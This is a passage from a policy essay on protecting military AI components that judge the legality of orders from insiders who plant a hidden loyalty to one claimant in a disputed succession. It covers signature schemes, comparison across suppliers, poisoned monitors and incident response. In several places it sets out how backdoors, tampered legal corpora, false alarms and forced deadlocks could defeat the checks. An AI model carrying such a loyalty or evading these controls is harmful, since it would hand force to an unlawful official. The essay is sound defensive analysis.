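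These figures assume that an honest holder always recognises a bad change. If honest holders notice it only half the time, each holder signs it with probability 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.5), or 52.5 percent. Two-of-two approval would then let the change through about 28 percent of the time, and three-of-five about 55 percent. Three-of-five does worse because the insider can ask five people and needs only three to sign. If none of them can detect a loyalty in the weights, the change passes under every scheme. The earlier figures therefore depend on the nuclear manual's requirement that both people be able to spot a wrong act.

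If any holder refuses to sign, the others should have to read the reason before their own signatures count. One holder who found a suspicious pattern in the matched disputes could then alert four others who had missed it.

The assumption of independence is just as fragile. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that one superior can direct three of the five holders. The failure rate becomes

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.021, or about 2 percent.

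That is roughly 18 times the rate for independent holders, and nearly all of it comes from the superior, so making the individual holders more trustworthy would barely reduce it. The risk is realistic at a developer as well as in a ministry. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that senior executives can bypass security and monitoring requirements. Forethought therefore recommends that different teams control different stages of development, even after AI can do most of the work.

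Each holder should sign with a separate key, because an assessor investigating a biased update would need to know who approved it. Cryptographers can instead split one key into shares so that any three produce a single signature, but that signature often doesn't reveal who took part.

### Choosing the key holders

A good key holder can understand the change and, like the assessors, is independent of both A and B. None of the obvious candidates fully meets both requirements.

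| Possible holder | What it could check | Who could put pressure on it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defence department** | The whole system, including secret texts. | The secretary, and therefore A or B. | It can't be a check on its own head. |
| **Supplier** | The training and packaging. | The department, which can end the contract. | It would be approving its own work. |
| **Inspector general** | The whole system, given the staff and clearances. | The president, who can dismiss the holder. | The office may lack AI specialists. |
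| **Legislature** | Reasons, test reports and indexes of secret texts. | Party leaders. | Members may side with A or B, and a veto may be unconstitutional. |
| **Courts** | Whether officials followed the law and the procedure. | Few people, if judges have secure tenure. | The same judges may later have to decide between A and B. |
| **Allied state** | Hashes, and tests it runs itself. | Neither official directly. | It can't see every secret, and may prefer one of them. |

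The supplier should have to sign every release to identify itself as the maker, but its signature shouldn't count towards the three required signatures. Counting it would let the company help approve its own work. It would also give the company a veto over military changes, which the Pentagon strongly objected to in its dispute with Anthropic.

Separate institutions are not always independent. According to a Department of Defense account, the military and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) share responsibility for the safety and security of American nuclear weapons. The NNSA, a civilian agency, designs, builds and dismantles the weapons, and the military has custody of them while they are in service. This division helps catch mistakes, but both bodies answer to the president.

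An allied state is the least familiar choice, although nuclear practice offers a partial precedent. American units in some NATO countries hold nuclear weapons for allied aircraft and hand them over only after valid orders arrive through both American and NATO channels. The Air Force also lets foreign nationals serve on two-person teams at allied bases if the host country runs an equivalent screening programme. Giving an ally a key to the legal-judgment component would go further than these arrangements, in which the ally takes part in a joint mission but cannot stop the United States from using other weapons.

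A single member of the majority party would be a poor choice to hold a legislature's key. Forethought recommends sharing sensitive information about AI projects with several representatives from all major parties. Similarly, using the legislature's key could require the agreement of one member from each side. That would make it harder for A's party to capture the key, but it would also make changes easier to block.

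The hardest decision is how many of the five keys to give to people under the president, because every choice creates at least one of two problems. If they hold three, a president who backs A can, in principle, get any change approved by giving orders or replacing people. If they hold only two, every change needs at least one outsider's agreement, so the outsiders can together block any change.

The department could narrow the outsiders' veto by requiring their signature only for changes that affect either who holds an office or when the component may answer "obey" instead of "refer". Security patches for ordinary software could go ahead without an outside signature, but new weights would always need one because they can affect every answer.

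### The constitutional objection

In the United States, requiring an outsider's approval may be unconstitutional. The president is commander in chief, and anyone who can block a change to a military system can influence what the military does. Suppose the AI wrongly refuses orders to fire on an invading force, and correcting it requires the signature of a legislator who wants something in return. The legislator would then have some control over the battle without the responsibility of command.

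Two Supreme Court decisions strongly support the objection to giving a congressional committee a key. In 1983 the court struck down a law that let one house of Congress overrule a decision of the executive branch. In 1986 it ruled that Congress can't give executive power to an official whom it can remove.

One reply is that a key holder controls changes to software, not orders. A president who thinks the component is wrong can still send the order through human officers, who can judge whether it is lawful. This reply is persuasive as long as human officers and soldiers could carry out the order. In a mostly automated force, a key holder's control over the software would come close to command of the force.

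Another reply is that the Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces and decide what to fund, so Congress could refuse to pay for a component that is changed without specified approvals. It would then be setting a rule in advance instead of overruling individual decisions. This argument is stronger if an inspector general holds the key than if Congress does.

The executive can also accept a limit voluntarily. At Quebec in 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that neither country would use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent, and Britain gave its consent in July 1945. Forethought cites the Quebec Agreement as a model for sharing decisions about AI between countries. It also favours contracts that let both a government and its supplier veto especially dangerous projects. A later president could withdraw from such a commitment, but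 doing so would at least warn everyone else.

Giving outsiders advance notice of a change, without the power to block it by refusing to sign, would probably avoid the objection. Congress already requires advance notice of large arms sales. It could also require the department to send a committee the hash, the reason and the test report for each new set of weights 30 days before installation. The committee could question officials, publicise its concerns or propose a law.

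For the United States, the most realistic arrangement is probably advance notice to Congress, with keys for officials whose independence rests on a statute. This arrangement would protect less against a determined president than an outside veto would. Other countries have more freedom. Germany's parliament, for example, must approve armed deployments abroad, normally beforehand, so giving it a key would be a much smaller change from existing practice.

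### Deadlock and dismissal

Key holders may disagree about who holds an office, just as others do. Suppose a court rules that B is the lawful secretary, and the department wants to add the ruling to the legal corpus. Two of the five holders support A and one is unreachable, so only two will sign. That is too few to approve the change, and the component goes on using a corpus that lacks the ruling.

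While a request is stuck, the component should send any order that depends on that request to a human. The department could also make it easier to increase caution than to reduce it. The Department of Defense manual does this for nuclear weapons by letting each military service add stricter restrictions but not change the approved safety rules on its own. Similarly, any two key holders could require the component to refer all contested cases to a human, and three would have to agree to end that requirement.

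It would be risky to let any one holder use that power alone. If each of five holders has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, there is about a 23 percent chance that at least one is working for an insider (1 − 0.95⁵), but only about a 2.3 percent chance that at least two are. Changing the address that receives referrals should still require three signatures. Otherwise, the insider could use the extra caution to send every contested case to one of A's allies.

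A could try to win the argument by dismissing key holders. If A replaced two of them with allies whose keys worked immediately, A would need only one more signature. The chance of getting it from a compromised holder among the other three would be about 14 percent (1 − 0.95³), compared with the original 0.12 percent chance of getting enough signatures. Three such replacements would let A approve any change.

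The machines can make this harder by accepting a new holder's key only after three existing holders have signed the new list. But if the dismissed holders' keys stopped working at once, A could still cause a deadlock. After two dismissals, all three remaining holders would have to sign, and they would all be available only 73 percent of the time. After three dismissals, too few holders would remain to approve any change.

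A dismissed holder's key should keep working until the replacement's key takes effect. A holder might deserve immediate removal for misconduct, so three of the other four holders should be able to suspend the key. Under these rules, a dismissal alone would not change the balance among the holders during a crisis.

Legal protection alone would be too slow. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. In September a federal judge found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors general. A ruling eight months later wouldn't help in a dispute that lasts a weekend. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but expects technically enforced ones to be harder for a leader to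 remove alone. That holds only if the leader can't order an administrator to install software that ignores the list of keys. Attestation could reveal that the software had been replaced, but perhaps not before the brigade moves.

### Emergency overrides

Getting three signatures will sometimes take too long, for example when an attacker is exploiting a security hole in the component's software, or when a fault is making the component refuse lawful orders during combat. If no emergency procedure exists, staff will probably improvise one, and an insider could take advantage of the confusion.

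The Department of Defense manual allows departures from its nuclear safety rules in an emergency, but even then American crews must keep custody of a weapon until a valid order allows them to transfer it to an ally. Nobody may use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order, also in an emergency. The Air Force allows departures from its two-person rule when there is an immediate threat to people or to the weapon's security, but it doesn't count a war exercise as an emergency.

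An override for the component could follow the same pattern, with any two of the five holders able to use it. They could use it to install a security patch for ordinary software or put the component into referral mode, but never to change the weights, the list of commanders, the law of succession or the list of key holders. These limits make the 2.3 percent chance that two holders are compromised much less dangerous, because the override couldn't directly turn "refer" into "obey" for A.

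Each use should trigger an immediate notice to all five holders, with a written reason, and should expire after perhaps 72 hours unless a third holder signs. German law has a comparable safeguard. The government can deploy troops before parliament votes when danger is imminent, but it must then seek approval, and parliament can recall the troops.

A fault that appears in combat needs a different remedy, because correcting it might require new weights or instructions, which two or more people would have to approve. A commander should be able to bypass the component and give the order to human soldiers. Someone giving an unlawful order could use the same bypass, but the soldiers would still have their ordinary duty to refuse the order if it were plainly unlawful. This safeguard weakens as machines replace soldiers. For a fully autonomous unit, the department would have to decide in advance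 whether it would rather risk a wrongful refusal in battle or an unlawful order that nobody can stop.

The department should also count how often staff use the override. Bunn and Sagan describe a Russian nuclear institute with two radiation detectors on the way to its vault. Every Thursday, work in the next building set off the more sensitive detector, so staff switched it off, and every insider knew which day to choose for a theft. If key holders used the component's override whenever an update was late, an insider could prompt them to use it by delaying an update.

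## Comparing separately built systems

Hashes, tests and second signatures are used to check one legal-judgment component at a time. A department that buys from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends for military AI, can also give each supplier's component the same dispute and treat disagreement as a warning. If an insider at one supplier has planted a loyalty to A, that supplier's component may answer "obey" while the others answer "refer".

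Comparing separately built components has a big advantage over testing before deployment, because nobody has to guess the activation condition. The department can run all the components on real orders as they arrive. A loyalty that stayed inactive in every test must activate in the crisis to be of any use to A, and the other components will be judging the same order then. But the comparison works only if the other components are free of hidden loyalties and don't make the same mistakes.

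### What has to differ

Systems sold under three different brand names may not be independent. An insider who can reach something they all share can bias all of them, and they will then agree.

| What the components might share | How one insider could bias them all | What the department should require |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | Every supplier adapts the same model, which already contains a backdoor. | Different base models of known origin. |
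| **Training data** | A government lawyer writes model answers that favour A, and every supplier trains on them. | Different authors for each supplier. |
| **Legal corpus** | A clerk marks B's memorandum as revoked in the only copy. | Separate copies, kept by different offices. |
| **Staff** | An engineer at the company that hosts all the components edits their instructions. | Nobody with access to more than one component. |
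| **Update channel** | One administrator installs the same altered settings everywhere. | Separate administrators and signing keys. |

The legal corpus is harder to build separately because the components have to apply the same law. Separate offices should collect the texts from the bodies that issue them, and the department can then compare hashes of the copies. A mismatch between hashes is much clearer evidence of tampering than a mismatch between the systems' answers.

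The suppliers also need the same official rules for doubtful cases, so comparing their systems won't reveal a rule that somebody chose to help A. The systems also share the software that collects their answers and decides what to do with them. This software can be short enough for people to read in full, and they should, because an insider who altered it could make it ignore the systems' answers.

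### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Engineers have long used the same idea for ordinary software. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and follows the majority. Engineers usually calculate the benefit by assuming that the versions fail independently, so that two rarely fail on the same input.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

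Knight and Leveson then ran a million random tests on each program. Six programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would have been expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults appeared in more than one program, and programs from the two universities shared faults. For example, more than one programmer checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. One explanation Knight and Leveson offered is that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. They concluded that the method may be less reliable than the usual calculation suggests, not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that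 no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. Contested successions are so rare that a department couldn't establish independence from experience either.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Two or more of their 48 programs failed on 429 of a million tests, when about 115 such tests were expected. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

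Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting unusually bad programs, since the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three only 419 times. This is fairly encouraging for a department worried about an insider at one supplier, because a tampered component would also be in the minority. But voting can't correct a mistake that most of the programs share.

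### Shared errors among language models

Language models share mistakes too, including about law. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without letting them look anything up. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that erred at random would choose the same one a third of the time. Models that erred chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The majority answer of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. The vote counted weak and strong models equally, so a vote among the best few might have done better.

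Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of buying from several suppliers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on a public set of test questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent expected by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. A Google model and one from another company, Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A department therefore has to ask where a base model came from rather than rely on the supplier's name.

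*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern among models that judge which of two answers is better. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, leading models from different companies scored 0.42 on one benchmark, about the same as two models from Google's Gemini family (0.40). A leading model paired with an open-weight one scored 0.07. Mixing the two kinds may therefore give a department more independent answers, but the open-weight judges were less accurate, so more of the disagreements would come from ordinary mistakes.

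A department can also measure how similar two models are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the answers of 38 models using file compression, which shortens two texts more when they have patterns in common. They then checked how often each pair made the same mistakes on other questions. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

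Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs written by 12 models and found that their failures coincided more on extreme inputs than on typical ones. Voting among three programs gave 43 percent of the gain that independent failures would have given, and 27 percent when one model had written all three. The dispute between A and B is an extreme case for the law of succession, so honest components may be least independent in that dispute, when the department needs them to differ.

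### What agreement and disagreement mean for A and B

Suppose components X, Y and Z come from three suppliers, and all three produce the answer that the brigade should obey A. They may agree because the law clearly favours A, because they share the same misinterpretation of the memorandum, or because an insider removed it from a corpus that they share. The answers would look the same in each case, so the department should rely on the agreement only as far as it has checked that the systems are separate.

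If one system answers "obey" while two others answer "refer", somebody may have tampered with the first, or the law may be unclear. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested how consistently commercial models from several companies applied the same written rules to customer-support conversations. On a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement between models from different companies was 0.71 with rules in English and 0.55 with rules in Korean. When the same model was given the same request again, agreement between its answers ranged from 0.74 to 0.97, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement between models. Asking for reasons before the verdict narrowed the gap but did not close it.

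Models also tend to struggle where people disagree. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models agreed on 79 of 100 moral questions, and philosophers already dispute most of the other 21. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) reports that models wrongly detected implied citations in French judgments 1.7 times as often where legal experts had disagreed, and were no less confident in those cases. More encouragingly, the models in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) chose "hard to say" more often when human annotators were split.

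An "obey" from X alone in the dispute between A and B therefore deserves investigation but is weak evidence of tampering. The matched test, with the names swapped, would show whether X favours A or only interprets the law differently from Y and Z.

### A baseline from neutral cases

To know whether a disagreement is unusual, the department needs a record of how often the components disagree on neutral cases, where nobody has a reason to bias them. These cases should involve invented officials and be about as hard as the real dispute. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies hard legal questions by finding appeal rulings with at least one dissenting judge, and the department could build its neutral cases from such rulings.

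Suppose X differs from both Y and Z in 30 of 500 neutral cases, or 6 percent. The department then runs 100 equally hard disputes involving A, and X differs from both in 15. If X's rate were still 6 percent, the chance of 15 or more would be about 0.1 percent. News coverage of A could have caused the change, but the department would know to examine X.

Unusual agreement can also suggest that an insider has tampered with both systems. If X and Y normally differ in 20 percent of hard cases, the chance that they agree on all 30 disputes involving A is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1 percent.

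The department should keep a separate record for each pair of models, because some are naturally more alike than others. Tieman and Markou estimate how often two models would make the same mistake by chance. They use each model's error rate and how strongly other models tend toward the same wrong answer on each question. A department with only three components would have to run additional models to estimate that tendency. It would also have to repeat the neutral cases whenever a supplier delivered new weights, since the new model might disagree with the others on different cases.

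### Choosing a decision rule

The department has to decide in advance what the brigade's systems will do when the components disagree. In the running example, the brigade is still in barracks, where B wants it to stay.

| Rule | Whom it favours | What an insider with one component could do |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow the majority** | Whichever official two components support, rightly or wrongly. | Add a second vote for A when one honest component makes a mistake. |
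| **Obey only if all agree** | B, because the brigade stays put unless every component accepts A's order. | Refuse every order and keep the brigade from moving. |
| **Refer any disagreement to a human** | Whoever has influence over that human or gains from delay. | Force referrals, perhaps too many for staff to read. |

Majority voting gives an insider the best chance of getting a wrong "obey". Suppose the insider's component always accepts A's order, and each of the two honest components wrongly accepts it 5 percent of the time. Under majority voting, one honest component's mistake is enough, and the chance of at least one is 9.75 percent (1 − 0.95²) if the mistakes are independent. Under the other two rules, both honest components have to make the mistake, which has a 0.25 percent chance if their mistakes are independent, but a 2.5 percent chance if half of each component's mistakes coincide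 with the other's.

If every component must approve an order before the force obeys it, an insider can paralyse the force by tampering with just one. The insider could train that component to answer "refuse" whenever two people claim the same post, which would look like caution. Suppose A and B both claim to be secretary, and B, the lawful one, orders a brigade to protect the legislature. The component would refuse the order, keeping the brigade out of A's way. It would also block A's own orders to the brigade, but A may not need the brigade if a few battalions are already loyal to A.

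Some older systems could stop safely when their programs disagreed. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, whose wing-flap control disconnected if its two programs differed by too much for too long. This was safe because the crew could still land using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red, which was safe for the trains. Standing still may not be safe for a brigade during a coup, or for anyone else.

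Referral to a human is the nearest equivalent, and a human may add more independent evidence than another model would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But referring every disagreement over routine orders would take a lot of people's time. If each of three components independently gave a wrong answer 5 percent of the time, at least one would be wrong on about 14 percent of orders (1 − 0.95³). A brigade that receives 200 orders a day would refer about 29.

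A department could follow the majority on routine orders and refer to a human any disagreement about using force at home or about who holds an office. Cases with two claimants should still go to a human even if all the components agree. These humans must be independent of both A and B and able to answer quickly. If they don't answer in time, the brigade needs a second person to ask, since treating silence as a refusal would again let an insider keep the brigade from moving.

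### Where to buy the monitors

A department may also use a monitor, a separate model that watches the component and raises an alarm. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that an insider can corrupt a monitoring model too. The department should therefore buy the monitor from a company that had no part in building the component, and require that the two use different base models. If one company supplied both, the same insider could plant a loyalty to A and stop the monitor from reporting it.

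The choice of buyer also matters. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, an article from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the only agencies able to look for secret loyalties in government models belong to the executive branch. That branch has power over the developers and may want models loyal to itself, so the article calls for an evaluator outside it. If the buyer were inside that branch, A's office could choose the monitor for the component that judges A's orders. An American inspector general also belongs to the executive branch, so on this argument Congress's audit office would be a better buyer. A supplier that earned most of its money from the Pentagon might still be reluctant to report a loyalty to the secretary, so the audit office should prefer one with little other defence business.

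## What to do when tampering is suspected

Suppose the defence secretary dies on a Friday morning. By evening, component X has told the brigade to obey A, while Y and Z have referred the case to a human. An assessor then finds that X's legal corpus no longer matches the outside index of texts in force. The cause could be tampering or a clerk's mistake, and the brigade may have to act before anyone knows which. The department therefore needs a response plan that is safe in both cases. It also has to write the plan long before a crisis, when nobody can tell whether it would help A or B. A sensible order is:

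1. Preserve the logs and an exact copy of the running version.
2. Stop all updates.
3. Move legal decisions to named humans.
4. Restore an earlier version of the affected part.
5. Investigate who made the change, and why.
6. Notify the people and institutions that need to know.

Copying the system, stopping updates and bringing in humans are easy to reverse, so staff can do all three within an hour on fairly weak evidence. Restoring an old version or accusing an employee requires stronger evidence. Formal notices can wait a little, but other units that run the same version need a warning at once.

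### Preserving the evidence

If someone has wrongly marked B's memorandum as revoked, an administrator who corrects the label immediately could destroy evidence of who changed it and when. Restarting the machine could also erase anything stored only in its memory, such as an adapter an insider had loaded alongside the approved weights.

Two people who don't administer the system should therefore copy its storage and memory first, hash the copy, and send the hash to a body outside the department. The copy should include the weights, instructions, filters, retrieval settings, legal corpus and list of commanders, as well as A's exact message and the passages that the search software found for it.

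With all of this, an assessor can replay A's order later and change one thing at a time. If putting the memorandum back changes the system's answer from "obey" to "refer", the corpus was probably the cause. If no change outside the weights affects the answer, the assessor should examine the weights more closely.

The developer and the hosting company hold other logs, which their computers may delete automatically after a few weeks. The department should order both companies to keep these logs, and the contracts should require them to comply.

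### Moving decisions to named humans

Because stopping updates leaves any existing tampering in place, humans have to take over the component's legal decisions while the investigation continues.

The plan should name individuals and their substitutes rather than offices, because A may control who fills an office. None of them should owe their job to A or B, and the component's administrators shouldn't be able to edit their contact details. If the brigade receives 200 orders a day and each takes five minutes to check, one officer would need nearly 17 hours, or more than two shifts, to check them all. The department could reduce this by letting Y and Z handle routine orders, provided they don't share the suspect part.

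The suspect AI can keep running while staff record its answers but don't act on them. If the insider hasn't heard about the investigation, those answers may provide more evidence.

### Restoring an earlier version

Restoring an earlier version helps only if that version predates the tampering. Suppose an insider at the developer trained a loyalty to A into version 14 of the model, and version 15, which the department now uses, inherited it. Going back to version 14 would not remove the loyalty, but the restored file would match its stored hash, so staff might wrongly believe they had solved the problem. Version 13 would be safe unless the loyalty came from the base model, in which case every version might contain it.

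| Affected part | What to restore | Why that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions or settings** | The last signed file from before the change. | The same person may have made earlier changes. |
| **Legal corpus** | The last version that matched the outside index, plus each genuine text issued since. | Someone may have kept a text out of the index too. |
| **Weights swapped after approval** | The approved file. | The approved file may contain a different loyalty. |
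| **Weights biased in training** | A version from before the insider had access. | Older versions may share the same base model or data. |

The assessor can often narrow down the date of the change by replaying A's order on old versions. With 60 monthly releases of the instructions and corpus, the assessor tests one near the middle to learn whether the change came before or after it, then repeats this with the half that contains the change. Six tests are enough, because 2⁶ is 64. This works only if the answer changed once and stayed changed. For weights, the assessor should run the full set of matched disputes on each version, since ordinary retraining can also change an answer.

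Restoring a version that is too old can cause a new error. If B's memorandum is a week old, restoring a month-old corpus would remove it, which would suit an insider who favours A. When the department restores old weights, it should keep its current security patches.

Restoring weights requires the same three signatures as installing new ones. The named humans should keep making the decisions until the key holders agree.

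### An insider who raises a false alarm

An insider can use the response plan to disable a component that is working correctly. For example, the component may correctly refer a commander's order to a human, and an ally of the commander may then falsely report that it has been tampered with. If the plan lets the commander's staff decide instead, or restores a version that favours the commander, the ally has bypassed the check without altering any file.

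It is hard to judge from an alarm alone whether tampering has occurred. Suppose the department's warning system catches 90 percent of tampering and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the weeks without any. If tampering occurs in one week in 1,000, only about 8 percent of alarms are right:

(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083.

In a disputed succession, the chance of tampering might be 10 percent, and the same alarm would then be correct about 91 percent of the time. But if there is also a 20 percent chance that an insider would fake an alarm during the dispute, it would be correct only about a third of the time.

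The department can still respond quickly if an insider would gain very little from a false alarm. Anyone on the staff should be able to have the evidence copied, since this does no harm. The approval rules already require two key holders to suspend the component's answers in contested cases, and they can recompute a disputed hash themselves. An alarm should never turn "refer" or "refuse" into "obey". Any order the component had stopped should stay stopped until one of the named humans approves it and records a reason.

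The insider could also tamper with the plan months earlier, for example by adding an ally to the list of named humans. Changes to the plan or the list should therefore require three signatures, like changes to the referral address.

### The proposed American rules

Pentagon contract rules require many contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours if they affect protected defence information, and to keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. Those rules deal mainly with hacked networks, so they may not apply when an employee uses authorised access to bias a model.

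Senator Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, introduced as S. 4656 in June 2026, comes closer. In the text published by the Senate, the bill's own 72-hour deadline covers tampering with training data, checkpoints, system prompts (standing instructions), safety filters and update mechanisms, as well as retrieval corpora. A supplier would have seven days to report a material vulnerability, a backdoor or seriously worrying behaviour such as deception. The secretary would then have seven days to notify the House and Senate armed services committees.

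A hidden loyalty could fall under either deadline. If the supplier finds poisoned training data, it has 72 hours. If it finds only that the model favours A, it could argue that it has seven days.

If the supplier discovers the altered corpus at 6 p.m. on Friday, its report is due at 6 p.m. on Monday, and Congress might not hear until the Monday after that, ten days after the discovery. For a backdoor, Congress might wait 14 days. If the department finds the problem itself, the limit is seven days. A and B could settle their dispute in hours, so even the 72-hour report might arrive too late to affect it. These are only maximums, but an acting secretary who benefits from the tampering has no reason to hurry.

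Other parts of S. 4656 would help more on the Friday evening. Before approving a "high-consequence" AI application, the department would need logs good enough for an investigation and procedures for carrying on if someone compromised the system. A named human would need the "practical ability" to pause it or switch it off. The bill's list of such applications doesn't include legal-judgment components. One would be covered if it were part of a listed application, such as an autonomous weapon. Otherwise, the secretary would have to add it under a clause on risks that include the unlawful use of force.

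In October, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a bill from Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks. The bill would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million to report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours. They would have to report a vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that it was material.

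The companies would also have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights and training, and certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate. That would give an investigator a recent list of people who could have planted a hidden loyalty, which may be more useful than the incident report. But a small firm that maintains only the legal corpus could fall below the $100 million threshold.

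The U.S. Senate's draft of the annual defence authorisation act, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), already contains a similar provision, a section on "insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance" for large AI contractors. The armed services committee approved the bill in June.

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May, would set up a single Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents, including cases where a system operates outside its approved legal limits. After the most serious incidents, the department would have to confirm that its planned fixes were in place before continuing to use the system. The draft requires "prompt" reports but does not specify a number of hours. In a law firm's summary, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, Brown notes that many details remain vague.

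It is still uncertain which of these duties, if any, will become law. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the authorisation act, but in the Senate only the committee had approved one. No final act for 2027 appears to have emerged by early December.

### When the suspect is a senior official

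Under S. 4656, the supplier would report to the under secretary for research and engineering, who works for the defence secretary. The defence secretary would pass the report to six other recipients, including the department's chief information officer and the head of Cyber Command, and would write the notice to Congress. If A is acting secretary, A would receive a report that might implicate A's own allies and decide how to describe it to the congressional committees. The secretary would also decide which models are important enough to require reporting.

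The U.S. Senate text doesn't name the inspector general as a recipient, although it leaves other reporting duties in place. A simple improvement would be to require the supplier to send its first report to the inspector general and both committees at the same time as the under secretary. No recipient could then delay or rewrite the report before the others saw it.

The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate without waiting for the secretary to ask, but the secretary can stop an inquiry that involves certain sensitive matters, such as operational plans or intelligence, to protect national security. The inspector general then has 30 days to tell Congress, and the secretary has another 30 days to give reasons. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, as happened in January 2025.

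Whistleblowers may know things that don't appear in any log. A clerk might know that A's staff told the lawyers what to conclude about B's memorandum before anyone had analysed it. Federal law protects service members who take such information to Congress or an inspector general, and gives defence contractors' employees similar protection. But protection often comes late. If a contractor punishes an employee for speaking up, for example, the inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate.

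The House Armed Services Committee draft would add a protected way for troops, civilian staff and contractors at every level to report AI incidents in good faith. The department couldn't punish someone "on the basis of that report alone". The word "alone" weakens the protection, because a hostile superior could cite another reason as well.

Secrecy makes it harder to act on suspected tampering. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to Congress. In August 2019 an intelligence officer used this route to complain about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it after the Office of Legal Counsel advised that it didn't meet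 the legal definition. Congress received the complaint about six weeks after the officer filed it. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

The inspector general had told Congress in early September that the complaint existed, which made it much harder to suppress. An inspector general could also tell Congress about a complaint concerning the component, but probably not within a single weekend.

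### The argument over reporting duties

The sponsors argue that the Pentagon knows too little about the companies it depends on. Gillibrand told Vincent that the department was moving towards deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Banks said the reporting rules would give the department "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats". Their argument has considerable merit, because a supplier may be the only one able to see that someone has poisoned its training data, and in that case the department can't respond unless the supplier reports it.

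Banks is especially worried about Chinese nationals in American AI laboratories, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. An insider who wants to help A could easily be an American with no foreign ties. A duty to report altered files would cover that person, but extra screening of foreign staff would not.

Critics can object that certifying everything every 90 days takes staff time, and that heavy conditions may put companies off military work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) warned that "punitive strings" discourage firms from becoming defence suppliers. The letter was objecting to limits on share buybacks, but a supplier could make the same argument about AI reporting. That argument is less persuasive for a company with a $200 million contract than for a small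 company.

Leaks are a more serious problem. A report under S. 4656 would describe how the tampering worked and which parts of the system it affected, and it would go to many offices. If it leaked, other insiders could learn the method, or the suspect could be alerted and destroy evidence. The bill requires the secretary to set up procedures to protect such information, but these would do little if the suspect worked in an office that received the report.

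Broad reporting duties could also produce too many reports. S. 4656 covers credible evidence of attempts to steal weights, and also "any materially concerning model behavior" that the supplier hasn't already disclosed. Suppliers that fear penalties may report every odd test result, and officials may stop reading the reports carefully, as the guards at Y-12 stopped checking their alarms. The House draft would reduce this problem by sorting incidents according to whether they need a local, programme-level or department-wide response.

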